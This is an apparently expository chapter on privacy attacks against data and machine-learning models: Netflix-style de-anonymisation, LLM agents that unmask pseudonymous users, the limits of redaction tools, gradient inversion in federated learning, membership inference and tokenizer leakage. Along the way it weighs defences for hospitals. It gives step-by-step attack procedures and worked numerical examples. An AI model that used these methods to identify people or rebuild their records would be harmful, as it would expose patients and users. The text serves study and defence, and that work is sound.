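"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" (2008) reports that eight film ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of records in the Netflix Prize dataset, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68 per cent. An attacker without dates could still single out 84 per cent by knowing six of eight films outside the 500 most rated.

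An attacker needs to know only a few films because an unrelated record is unlikely to match on all of them. Suppose such a record matches what the attacker knows about each film with probability at most 0.1. The expected number of wrong records that match on all m films is then at most 480,189 × 0.1^m. For m = 8 this is about 0.005, so a record that matches on all eight is almost certainly the right one.

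Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the attack also had to detect when a person was missing from the file. Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, and it usually correctly reported no match. They also obtained the true ratings of two acquaintances whose records were in the file. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other, far too few to prevent identification.

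The best-known part of the study has the weakest statistical support. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb with the Netflix file and found two matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. One of the matched records suggested the person's politics and religious views. Nobody confirmed the two identities, and Narayanan and Shmatikov call the comparison a proof of concept that does not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find.

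The hospitals' records have the same structure as the ratings. A patient's long series of visit dates and blood counts is probably unique, and a colleague or relative may know a few of its entries.

### People behind pseudonyms

The Netflix attack needs structured data. Until recently, a skilled investigator needed hours to link a pseudonymous account to a person through ordinary prose. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) uses large language models to do this work.

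Testing such an attack requires people whose identities are known, so one group consisted of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

The team also attacked real research data. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. For 33 who had discussed their past research, the agent proposed 11 names, and the team judged nine correct. The team checked the names manually, so the true figure is uncertain.

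*Precision* and *recall* describe the results. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right, and recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker identifies correctly.

| People to identify | Where the attacker looked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | Open web | 90% | 67% |
| 25 academics on the forum site Reddit | Open web | 72% | 52% |
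| 36 Reddit users discussing careers | Open web | 90% | 25% |
| 33 interviewed scientists | Open web | 82% | 27% |
| 987 people with LinkedIn profiles | 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 99% | 45% |
| 9,781 Reddit users discussing films | 9,781 profiles from other film forums | 99% | 2.8% |
| 5,000 Reddit users | 10,000 profiles written at least a year later | 99% | About a third |

In the last three rows, the attacker searched a fixed set of candidates. One model extracted personal details from the posts, and a second turned each profile into a list of numbers so that similar profiles could be found quickly. Stronger models examined the closest candidates and chose one or none. The attacker then used a confidence score or a series of comparisons between proposed matches to decide which answers to keep. In the LinkedIn test, similarity search alone reached 4.4 per cent recall at 99 per cent precision,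 compared with 45.1 per cent when models also reasoned about the candidates. An adaptation of the Netflix method reached 0.1 per cent.

The attack identifies people more often when they have written more. Among the film fans, at 90 per cent precision, it identified 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These people may be easier to find than most, because someone who links an account to a real name is not trying hard to hide. In the two Reddit tests with split profiles, the same person wrote both halves under one username, which may make the halves more alike than two separate accounts would be. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their measured recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks.

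Even if it does, precision would fall in a setting where most targets have no match to find. Let π be the share of targets who do have a match. Let t be the chance of naming such a person correctly, w the chance of naming the wrong person for them, and f the chance of naming anyone for a target without a match. Then

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an attack correctly identifies 50 per cent of the targets who have a match (t), names the wrong person for 0.5 per cent of them (w), and names someone for 1 per cent of the targets who have no match (f). Its precision is 99 per cent if every target has a match, 84 per cent if one in ten does, and 33 per cent if one in a hundred does. An attacker can raise precision by keeping only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack on the Reddit profiles would still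 find at least 9 per cent of the targets with a match at 90 per cent precision.

### What redaction tools remove

The usual defence for text is to find and mask personal details. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, so hospitals could use it without sending their notes to anyone. It labels eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

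On a standard benchmark of synthetic text, the filter found 98 per cent of the tokens that it should have masked, and 94 per cent of the tokens it masked were correct. Even at this rate, notes with 100,000 identifying tokens would keep about 2,000 of them. The model card also reports harder tests:

| Test | Share of personal details found |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 98% |
| Synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, before adaptation | 80% |
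| English, with a clue such as "my home number is" before the detail | 86% |
| English, with no clue at all | 58% |
| Phone numbers with no clue | 32% |
| Numbers spelled out as words | 67% |
| Text with unusual spacing | 63% |

The medical and legal result matters most to the hospitals. Only 41 per cent of what the filter masked in that dataset should have been masked, partly because the dataset counts only the author's own details as personal. Training the filter on a tenth of the dataset's examples raised both figures to about 96 per cent. A hospital would have to label some of its own notes to get a similar gain.

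The filter also does worse in several languages outside the benchmark. When a clue came before the detail, it found 96 per cent of details in English and 72 to 82 per cent in eleven other languages. It also has trouble when a note defines a code word early and gives the number it stands for much later. OpenAI states that the tool does not anonymise data, and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

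A perfect filter would still leave diagnoses, careers and projects in the text, because none of the eight labels covers them. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how well these details identify people. The study used 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to public pages about themselves. A language model wrote a fictional interview for each person using facts from those pages, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human judges could tell the fictional interviews from real ones 49.3 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Wen and Li knew every identity, so they could count errors exactly, which was impossible with the real interviews.

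The experiment tested fifteen set-ups of language models, most with web search, and blocked results from the original forum. The five strongest named between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the people correctly. Two of those five used models with published weights, so a company could not stop the attack by refusing service. When a person's page turned up in the search, the models named that person correctly 91 per cent of the time.

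Three models also identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. Taking a person's pages off the web would therefore not fully protect them.

To test defences, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews that at least one of twelve set-ups had solved. The figures below are therefore much higher than they would be for the full set and are useful only for comparing the defences.

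| Change to the interview | Average accuracy of the twelve set-ups | Strongest set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the rest | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Remove passages that earlier attacks relied on | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking with Presidio, a Microsoft tool, changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters. Most of what identified people was ordinary phrasing, such as a role combined with a project and a period of years. Adding false facts protected people better, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name. This defence also used a list of each person's identifying facts, which a hospital would not have. In medical records, false facts could also mislead doctors and spoil a model trained on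 the records.

Telling the attacking model to respect privacy lowered average accuracy to 21.6 per cent. That helps only if the attacker cannot change the instructions. In 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

Wen and Li warn that their figures do not estimate the risk for the general population, because everyone in the study had chosen to appear online. When they searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that passed their checks. A text that withstood an older model could easily have failed against a newer one. On the 143 unaltered interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) with search identified 42.0 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1 per cent at its highest reasoning setting.

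### Scrubbing text before training

Hospitals often plan to redact notes before training a language model on them. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, compared this approach with differentially private training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on legal cases, health-related text and emails, then queried it to try to recover personal details. Redaction reduced leaks but did not prevent them, because the tools missed some details and stricter redaction made the text less useful. Differentially private training that protected individual sentences also reduced leaks, but the attacks still recovered about 3 per cent of the personal details.

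Scrubbing protects a name wherever the tool recognises it, however often it occurs, but does not protect names the tool misses. DP training also covers those names, but its guarantee weakens for names that recur. A hospital could therefore scrub first and then train with DP, so that the noise limits the leakage of rare details the scrubbing missed.

Neither step removes what a public model learned before the hospitals adapted it. In Wen and Li's experiment, that knowledge was sometimes enough to name people from redacted interviews.

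### Rebuilding records from gradients

In federated learning the records never leave the hospital, and for years this was the main reason to call it private. The hospital sends gradients instead, and *gradient inversion* is an attack that rebuilds the records from them. Division can recover a single patient's record from a linear model's gradient, but it is not enough for real updates, which combine many records. Attackers have two ways to separate the records.

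One is to guess and adjust. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Work out the labels, such as the diagnoses, from the gradient.
2. Create random records of the right size.
3. Compute the gradient that these records would produce in the same model.
4. Measure how far it lies from the gradient the hospital sent.
5. Change the records slightly to reduce the distance, and repeat from step 3.

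In symbols, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

D(∇L(x\*, y\*), ∇L(x, y)) + λω(x)

Here x\* and y\* are the true records and labels, y stands for the labels from step 1, D is the distance, and ω penalises implausible records, such as images full of random specks. Guo and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the limit on the error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution, so large batches and detailed images are hard to rebuild this way.

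The second way recovers records exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, attack networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. Each neuron's gradient contains only the records that neuron responds to. If it responds to just one, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that record, but if it responds to several, the division gives a meaningless mixture.

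Suppose a batch holds three patients, aged 34, 51 and 62. For each neuron, the server sees the gradient for the weight on age and the gradient for the constant b:

| Neuron | Responds to | Gradient for age | Gradient for b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First patient | 6.8 | 0.2 | 34 |
| 2 | First and second | 18.7 | 0.4 | 46.75 |
| 3 | Second and third | 4.0 | 0.1 | 40 |

The server calculates the first patient's age from neuron 1, and the same division gives every other number in that record. It then runs the recovered record through its own copy of the model to find this patient's contributions to neuron 2, which are 3.4 and 0.1. Subtracting them leaves 15.3 and 0.3, whose ratio is 51, the second patient's age. Subtracting the second patient's contributions to neuron 3 leaves −6.2 and −0.1, whose ratio is 62, the third patient's age.

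The server does not know beforehand which neurons respond to a single record, so it tests each candidate record with every possible diagnosis and checks whether the combination would have produced the observed gradient for b. A genuine record passes with the right diagnosis, while a mixture of records fails with all of them, so the server knows which recovered records are real without having seen the originals.

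### What the server needs

Earlier attacks that relied on such neurons recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the server had tampered with the model. With peeling, an honest-but-curious server that changed nothing recovered much more of the smaller batches:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Phone sensor readings (HARUS) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
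| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A malicious server can do better by adjusting the constants in the first layer so that more neurons respond to only a few records. Using one batch of similar data to calibrate the change, it recovered the sensor readings completely in batches of up to 512. Without any such data, it recovered 98 per cent of a batch of 300 photographs.

Unusual records are recovered first, because they trigger neurons that rarely respond to anything else. For the hospitals, this suggests that a patient with a rare combination of results is the most exposed.

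The attack works only if the hospital sends the gradient of a single step and the network begins with a fully connected layer. Many image models don't begin with one, and in many federated systems each hospital takes several steps before sending an update. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave the case of several steps to future work. Their tests without tampering used a model with random weights, as at the start of training.

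These limits should not reassure the hospitals too much, because researchers have reported similar limits before and later work has gone past them. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) noted that attacks worked only for batches of up to 100 and that a leading attack relied on two strong assumptions. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues' *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) found existing attacks impractical when hospitals updated certain internal statistics of the model during training, but it also presented a new attack that worked in that setting.

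In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2024), Du, Hu and colleagues later tested attacks under realistic conditions and called them "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". The attacks worked only early in training, taking several local steps made them much harder, and simple measures such as rounding the gradients blocked them. Guo and colleagues also advised hospitals to use larger batches, take several local steps and check the model for tampering. They regarded attacks by malicious servers as easy to detect.

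The 2026 result weakens the first piece of that advice, since 128 was a large batch by earlier standards and the server did not need to tamper with anything. The advice about several local steps still stands, but only because nobody has yet shown that peeling works in that setting. Hiding the batch size may not help either. In Bouros and Liavas's *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), a different attack generally worked as well or better with a moderate overestimate of the batch size.

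Secure aggregation hides each hospital's individual gradient, which all these attacks start from. If three hospitals each compute one gradient on 64 records, the server receives a sum that behaves like one gradient on 192 records, or on 640 with ten hospitals. In the tests on photographs, a server that did not tamper recovered 1.9 per cent of a batch of 600. That is a large improvement but still about 11 images, although the sum would not reveal which hospital they came from.

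A malicious server can prevent this mixing. *ARES* (2026) describes an earlier attack, LOKI, in which the server sends each participant a differently altered model. The alterations keep the participants' gradients separate in the sum, so the server can recover records on a large scale without seeing any individual update. The hospitals can defend themselves by comparing the models they receive, since an honest server would send them all the same one.

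They can also add noise to their updates before sending them, which disturbs the division that the exact attack relies on. If noise adds 0.1 to both gradients of neuron 1, the ratio changes from 34 to 23, and the subtractions that follow also give wrong results. Unlike larger batches or extra local steps, noise calibrated for differential privacy also provides a proven privacy guarantee.

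## Experiments that try to recover training data from models

Attackers can directly examine ratings, redacted notes and gradients, all of which contain pieces of people's records. A finished model contains only weights, and an outside doctor sees only its answers. To measure how much those answers reveal, researchers train models on known data, attack them and count how often the attacks succeed.

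### Shadow models

Models tend to be more certain about records they trained on than about new ones, especially when they *overfit*, meaning that they fit the training data much better than other data. Shokri and colleagues based their membership inference attack on this difference. The attacker does not know in advance how certain the hospitals' model is about its own patients, so the attacker practises on imitations called *shadow models*:

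1. Collect records similar to the hospitals' data.
2. Train several shadow models, each on a different part of these records, with the same kind of software that the hospitals used.
3. Query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and label its answers "in" or "out".
4. Train a separate attack model to distinguish "in" answers from "out" answers.
5. Query the hospitals' model with the target's record and give its answer to the attack model.

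Shokri and colleagues tested a membership inference attack on hospital discharge records that Texas released for 2006 to 2009. They used 10,000 hospital stays to train a model on Google's commercial prediction service, which did not disclose its algorithm to customers. The model predicted which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. With ten shadow models, the attack was over 70 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For more than 20 of the procedures, over 85 per cent of the records that the attack classified as training data had been used in training.

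The results on other data varied widely:

| Data | Classes to choose from | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Share of named records that were members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping histories | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
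| Shopping histories | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The attack worked best on models whose accuracy dropped sharply on new records. Models with many classes were also easier to attack, because they return a probability for each class, which gives the attacker more information. A tuberculosis model that has two possible answers and does not overfit would therefore be harder to attack than one that chooses among 100 procedures. Overfitting does not fully explain the leakage, however, since a shopping model from Google's service leaked more than one from Amazon's that overfitted more.

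Attackers do not need records similar to the training data. Shokri and colleagues also started from random shopping histories, altered a few entries at a time and kept the changes that made the target model more confident. Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average. Shadow models trained on these records gave an attack about 90 per cent precision against the Google model, compared with 94 per cent when the attacker had real records.

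### Why average accuracy misleads

The team also trained its own neural network on the Texas data. The attack found 95 per cent of this model's members, and 77 per cent of the records it named were members. These figures imply that it wrongly named about 28 per cent of the non-members. If an attacker with the same success rates tested everyone in a district where 1,000 people are in the training data and 100,000 are not, the attack would name 950 members and about 28,000 other people. A person it named would therefore have about a 3 per cent chance of being in the data.

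In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should measure how many members of the training set an attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

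Real attacks can do better than chance on average and still fail to identify members reliably. The simplest attack classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low. On a standard set of small photographs, it was right about 60 per cent of the time. But when Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1 per cent of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48 per cent were members. None of the 1 per cent with the highest loss were members. The attack could therefore reliably identify some records that were not in the training data, but adversaries seldom want to know that.

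### The likelihood-ratio attack

A low loss proves little because some records are easy. Any competent model will diagnose a textbook case correctly, whether or not it trained on that patient. The *likelihood-ratio attack* of Carlini and colleagues corrects for this by asking how the model would treat one particular record in each case. For Maria's record, it works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with her record and half without.
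2. From each model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to her true diagnosis and converts it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with her record and another to the models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the hospitals' model, computes φ and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

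Suppose Maria's case is unusual. The models trained with her record have an average φ of 4 and the others an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the hospitals' model gives her diagnosis a probability of 97 per cent, φ is about 3.48 and the ratio is about 19, which is strong evidence that she was in the data. Suppose another patient's case is typical, with averages of 4.8 and 4.6. The hospitals' model gives this patient's diagnosis a higher probability, 99 per cent, but the ratio is about 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the patient was in the data.

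Carlini and colleagues compared this attack with older ones on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100:

| Attack | Average accuracy, 10 classes | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 10 classes | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as in Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
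| An older attack that targets only outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The attack on outliers has the lowest average accuracy of the four, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent it finds several times as many members of the training set as the original shadow-model attack.

The likelihood-ratio attack used 256 shadow models in these tests. Each took about six minutes to train, so the full set took about 26 hours, and the attacker could reuse it for every target. The attack deteriorated quickly with fewer than 64 models. It worked just as well when the shadow models shared no records with the target model, but less well when the attacker's records came from a different kind of source.

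Unusual records were the easiest to detect. When Carlini and colleagues added deliberately mislabeled photographs to the training data, the attack could distinguish models trained with and without them far more easily than it could for ordinary photographs. They also found two models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. A hospital therefore cannot treat a small gap as proof that a model protects its patients' records.

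### How reliable an accusation is

Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that tests of membership inference attacks overstate the danger. The tested models were often more overconfident than a careful developer would accept. Researchers sometimes used the target model's training records, which an outsider does not have, to set the threshold for classifying a record as part of the training set. They also usually assumed that half of the candidate records were in it.

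The last assumption matters a great deal, because accusations, like re-identifications, become less reliable when few candidates are real matches. If a share π of the candidates are members, the precision formula for re-identification becomes

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The likelihood-ratio attack on the ten-class photographs has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 8.4 per cent at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1 per cent. An attacker who sets the threshold from shadow models may miss the intended FPR, so the table also shows the effect of an actual FPR of 0.3 per cent.

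| Share of candidates who are members | Correct accusations at an FPR of 0.1% | Correct accusations at an FPR of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 76% |
| 1% | 46% | 22% |

Jebreel and Sánchez retested the attack on images, traffic signs and shopping records. Ordinary measures against overfitting weakened it considerably, and starting from a model pre-trained on other data weakened it further. Both also made the models more accurate. At a very low false-positive rate, the attack picked out noticeably different records each time the researchers repeated the training. Ranking the records by their likelihood ratio gave a more stable result.

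These findings are reassuring for a company whose customers are a small fraction of the population, but less so for the three hospitals. Few people in the district have HIV, and most of those with suspected tuberculosis may have gone to one of the three. An employer who already suspects that an employee belongs to this group starts with a π much higher than 1 per cent. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) also notes that small groups of patients often lead to heavy memorisation, and so regards medical models as more exposed than models trained on millions of samples.

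An attack's average success can also hide the patients at greatest risk. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that Knolle and colleagues audited medical imaging models with a likelihood-ratio test for each record. According to *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly, and these patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

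### Attacks on large language models

The likelihood-ratio attack takes a lot of compute to run against a language model, because the attacker has to train many other language models for comparison. Researchers tried attacks that skip this step, but these often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether skipping the step caused the failures or whether language models reveal little about which texts were in their training data.

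In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on text from the web to test membership inference attacks. The models had between 10 million and one billion weights. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. When they trained each model in the usual way, with one pass over a large dataset, the likelihood-ratio attack clearly beat guessing, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The AUC for the largest model was only 0.553.

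Training on the same data more than once made the models more vulnerable. When Hayes and colleagues trained twice on half the dataset, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. After ten passes over another dataset, it reached 0.797. A person whose details appear once in a huge collection of web pages is therefore hard to detect in this way. Patients may be easier to detect, because hospitals that adapt a model to a few thousand notes usually make several passes over them.

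Attacks that need less computation had sometimes looked much better because of how researchers tested them. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial model trained on, so many studies treated text from before its training cut-off date as members and later text as non-members. An attack can then succeed by recognising the date. If all the later notes mention a new drug, for example, a program can separate the two groups by searching for the drug's name, without using the model. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore checked the test data in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* with a program that used only the words in each text. It scored an AUC of 0.513, so the two groups were almost indistinguishable without a model.

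Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, conclude from such problems that accuracy and AUC are not enough to judge attacks on language models, and call for a shared benchmark. Their advice to match members with non-members is sound. But their survey lists Hayes and colleagues' study among those that assembled test data after the model was trained, even though that study drew members and non-members at random from one collection.

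### Models adapted to private text

Hospitals would more likely *fine-tune* an existing language model, training it further on their own notes. An attacker can then measure how much better the fine-tuned model predicts each word fragment in a suspected note than the original public model does. Earlier attacks averaged these differences over the whole text.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined ten million such differences in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* and found that a few extreme values dominate the average. Suppose a note that was not in the training data has ten fragments. The fine-tuned model predicts nine of them slightly worse than the public model does, with a difference of −0.1 each. It predicts the tenth much better, with a difference of +8, because that fragment is the name of a drug that appears in hundreds of the hospitals'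 other notes. The average is +0.71, which wrongly suggests that the note was in the training data.

Their attack slides a short window along the text and counts how many windows indicate membership. With windows of three fragments, the note has eight windows, and at most three of them contain the drug's name. The other five or more indicate non-membership, so the attack correctly classifies the note as a non-member. Across eleven datasets it found 14.6 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the best earlier attack. The attacker needs the model's probability for each fragment of a chosen text, which anyone with the weights can calculate and some online services return.

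*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data without using the model's probabilities. GPT-4 turns each suspected text into four multiple-choice questions about its details, and the fine-tuned model answers them. The text counts as training data if the model gets at least two right. The average AUC was 0.873 across six models and four datasets, and 0.815 on invented medical records.

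A model that guessed at random among four options would get at least two of the four questions right about 26 per cent of the time, so the rule would wrongly identify about a quarter of non-members as members even if their details were impossible to guess. The test shows that fine-tuned models retain facts from their training texts, which matters to the patients, but the rule is too loose to establish with confidence that a particular person's data was used in training.

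Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied what makes a fine-tuned model retain private details. In one experiment, they attached an invented identifier to each of a set of real medical cases and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then removed the case and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone, to test whether the models had memorised it. Models memorised more with smaller datasets, higher learning rates and longer training. Memorisation kept increasing until training had run for about ten times as long as the model took to stop improving on new cases. Ending training as soon as that improvement stopped prevented much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare, unpredictable details such as phone numbers.

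### Guessing a hidden attribute

*Model inversion* began in 2014 as a form of attribute inference against a model that used patients' genes to help choose their treatment. The attacker knows everything about a person except one feature, plus either the model's output for that person or the true outcome. The attacker tries each possible value of the missing feature and chooses the one that fits best, taking into account how common each value is.

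Suppose an employer knows that an employee has tuberculosis and wants to know whether the employee has used drugs. With the employee's age and blood counts, the hospitals' model gives a tuberculosis probability of 80 per cent for a drug user and 20 per cent for anyone else. If 10 per cent of patients have used drugs, Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 per cent

The employer's suspicion has tripled, but the outcome would be almost the same if the employee had never visited any of the hospitals, as with the smoker's insurance premium. Shokri and colleagues therefore do not count model inversion as a leak of training data.

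Researchers can measure what the training data contributed by running the same attack on people whose records were in it and on similar people whose records were not. If the attack guesses drug use correctly for 62 per cent of members and 60 per cent of non-members, having a person's record in the training data accounts for only two percentage points. A study that tests only members cannot separate this effect from correct guesses the attack would have made without their records.

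An attacker can also use a membership test to infer an attribute. The attacker completes Maria's record twice, once with drug use and once without, and runs the likelihood-ratio attack on both versions. If one version looks much more like a training record than the other, the attacker has evidence from her own record, not just from the general pattern. This works only if her record strongly affects the model, so it threatens unusual patients most.

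One form of model inversion, introduced in 2015, reconstructs a typical member of a class. The attacker starts with an arbitrary input and adjusts it until the model assigns it to the chosen class with high confidence. The result may resemble a real person if each class is one person, as in a face recognition system, but it is close to an average if the class contains many different things. When Shokri and colleagues tried the attack on a model that sorted photographs into classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, they could not recognise the reconstructed images, and none matched a training photograph.

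### Reading the make-up of a training set

Some facts about a whole training set are easy to read from a model's answers. Take the linear model f(x) = w · x + b with the squared error, and let y be 1 for patients with tuberculosis and 0 for everyone else. At the end of training the slope of the total error with respect to b is zero, so

Σ 2(f(x) − y) = 0

The average prediction over the training patients therefore equals the share who had tuberculosis. If an outside doctor queries the model with 1,000 similar patients and the average prediction is 0.31, the doctor can estimate that about 31 per cent of the hospitals' patients had the disease.

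Facts that the model does not predict, such as the rate of drug resistance, need a classifier that takes models as its input. An attacker can build one in four steps:

1. Assemble many artificial training sets, half with 10 per cent resistant infections and half with 20 per cent.
2. Train a shadow model on each.
3. Record each model's weights, or its answers to a fixed list of queries.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart, and apply it to the hospitals' model.

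An early attack of this type used a model's parameters to find out whether its training data included people of a particular race. Carlini and colleagues mention another, in which a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin machines revealed whether the machines were protected against two well-known chip flaws. The curious partner in the multi-party experiments and the word-frequency attack on language models also inferred properties from a model's answers.

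Tong and colleagues tested a related question on *tokenizers*, which split text into the fragments, or tokens, that a language model processes. Companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for. Software builds the list of tokens by repeatedly merging the most frequent combinations of characters in a large sample of text, usually from the same sources as the model's training data. An uncommon string that one source repeats often can become a token. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers include "davidjl", a string from a Reddit user's data.

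An attacker can test whether a particular website was in the text used to train a tokenizer. The attacker trains shadow tokenizers with and without that website, finds the tokens that appear only when it is included, and looks for them in the tokenizer's published vocabulary. In a test with 4,133 websites, Tong and colleagues trained 96 shadow tokenizers in just over two hours. Against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, the attack had an AUC of 0.771 and found 34.6 per cent of the included websites at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. For websites with 800 to 1,200 pages in the data, it found 62.5 per cent.

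Smaller token lists leaked less. With 80,000 tokens, the attack found 26.8 per cent of all included websites. Removing rare tokens reduced leakage somewhat, but it made the tokenizer less efficient, and large websites could remain detectable. The success rates come from tokenizers that the researchers built, which compressed text about as well as commercial ones. The researchers found similar distinctive tokens in commercial tokenizers but could not measure a success rate there without knowing the true training data. Hospitals that build their own tokenizer from patients' notes could accidentally publish a distinctive ward code or surname.

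### Defences under test

The obvious defence is for the service to return less information. Shokri and colleagues tried this with their own neural network for the Texas hospital data:

| Change to the model or its answers | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None: probabilities for all 100 procedures | 55% | 83% |
| Probabilities for the top three only | 55% | 83% |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal place | 55% | 81% |
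| Only the name of the likeliest procedure | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | 56% | 66% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35% | 52% |

Removing every probability lowered the attack's accuracy by only ten percentage points. A simple calculation shows why labels alone reveal membership. Suppose an attacker names a record as a member whenever the model labels it correctly. The true-positive rate is then the model's accuracy on training records, a, and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new records, b. If half the candidates are members, the attacker is right with probability

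(1 + a − b) / 2

The Texas model on Google's service was 66.8 per cent accurate on its training data and 51.7 per cent accurate on new data. Guessing that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly would therefore be right 58 per cent of the time on an equal mix of training and new records, without using confidence scores. Shokri and colleagues' attack did better than this rule because it also took into account which wrong label the model gave. The wrong labels a model gives to training records tend to differ from those it gives to new ones.

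The penalty on large weights was more effective because it reduced the overfitting that the attack exploits, and a moderate penalty did not harm the model. The strong penalty nearly defeated the attack but also ruined the model. All of these figures are average accuracies, so the 73 per cent may include few confident identifications. Carlini and colleagues list as an open question whether attacks that see only labels can identify anyone at a very low false-positive rate.

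For language models, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the private data into halves and train a reference model on one half. While training the main model on the other half, they penalise it whenever it gives a word fragment a much higher probability than the reference model does. The penalty therefore falls mainly on details that appear in only one half, such as a patient's phone number, rather than on patterns that both halves share. In their tests, this reduced memorisation to near the level of a model that had never trained on the data, with little loss of usefulness. Training with differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning in the same tests. However, the penalty has no mathematical guarantee, so a new attack might still recover the phone number.

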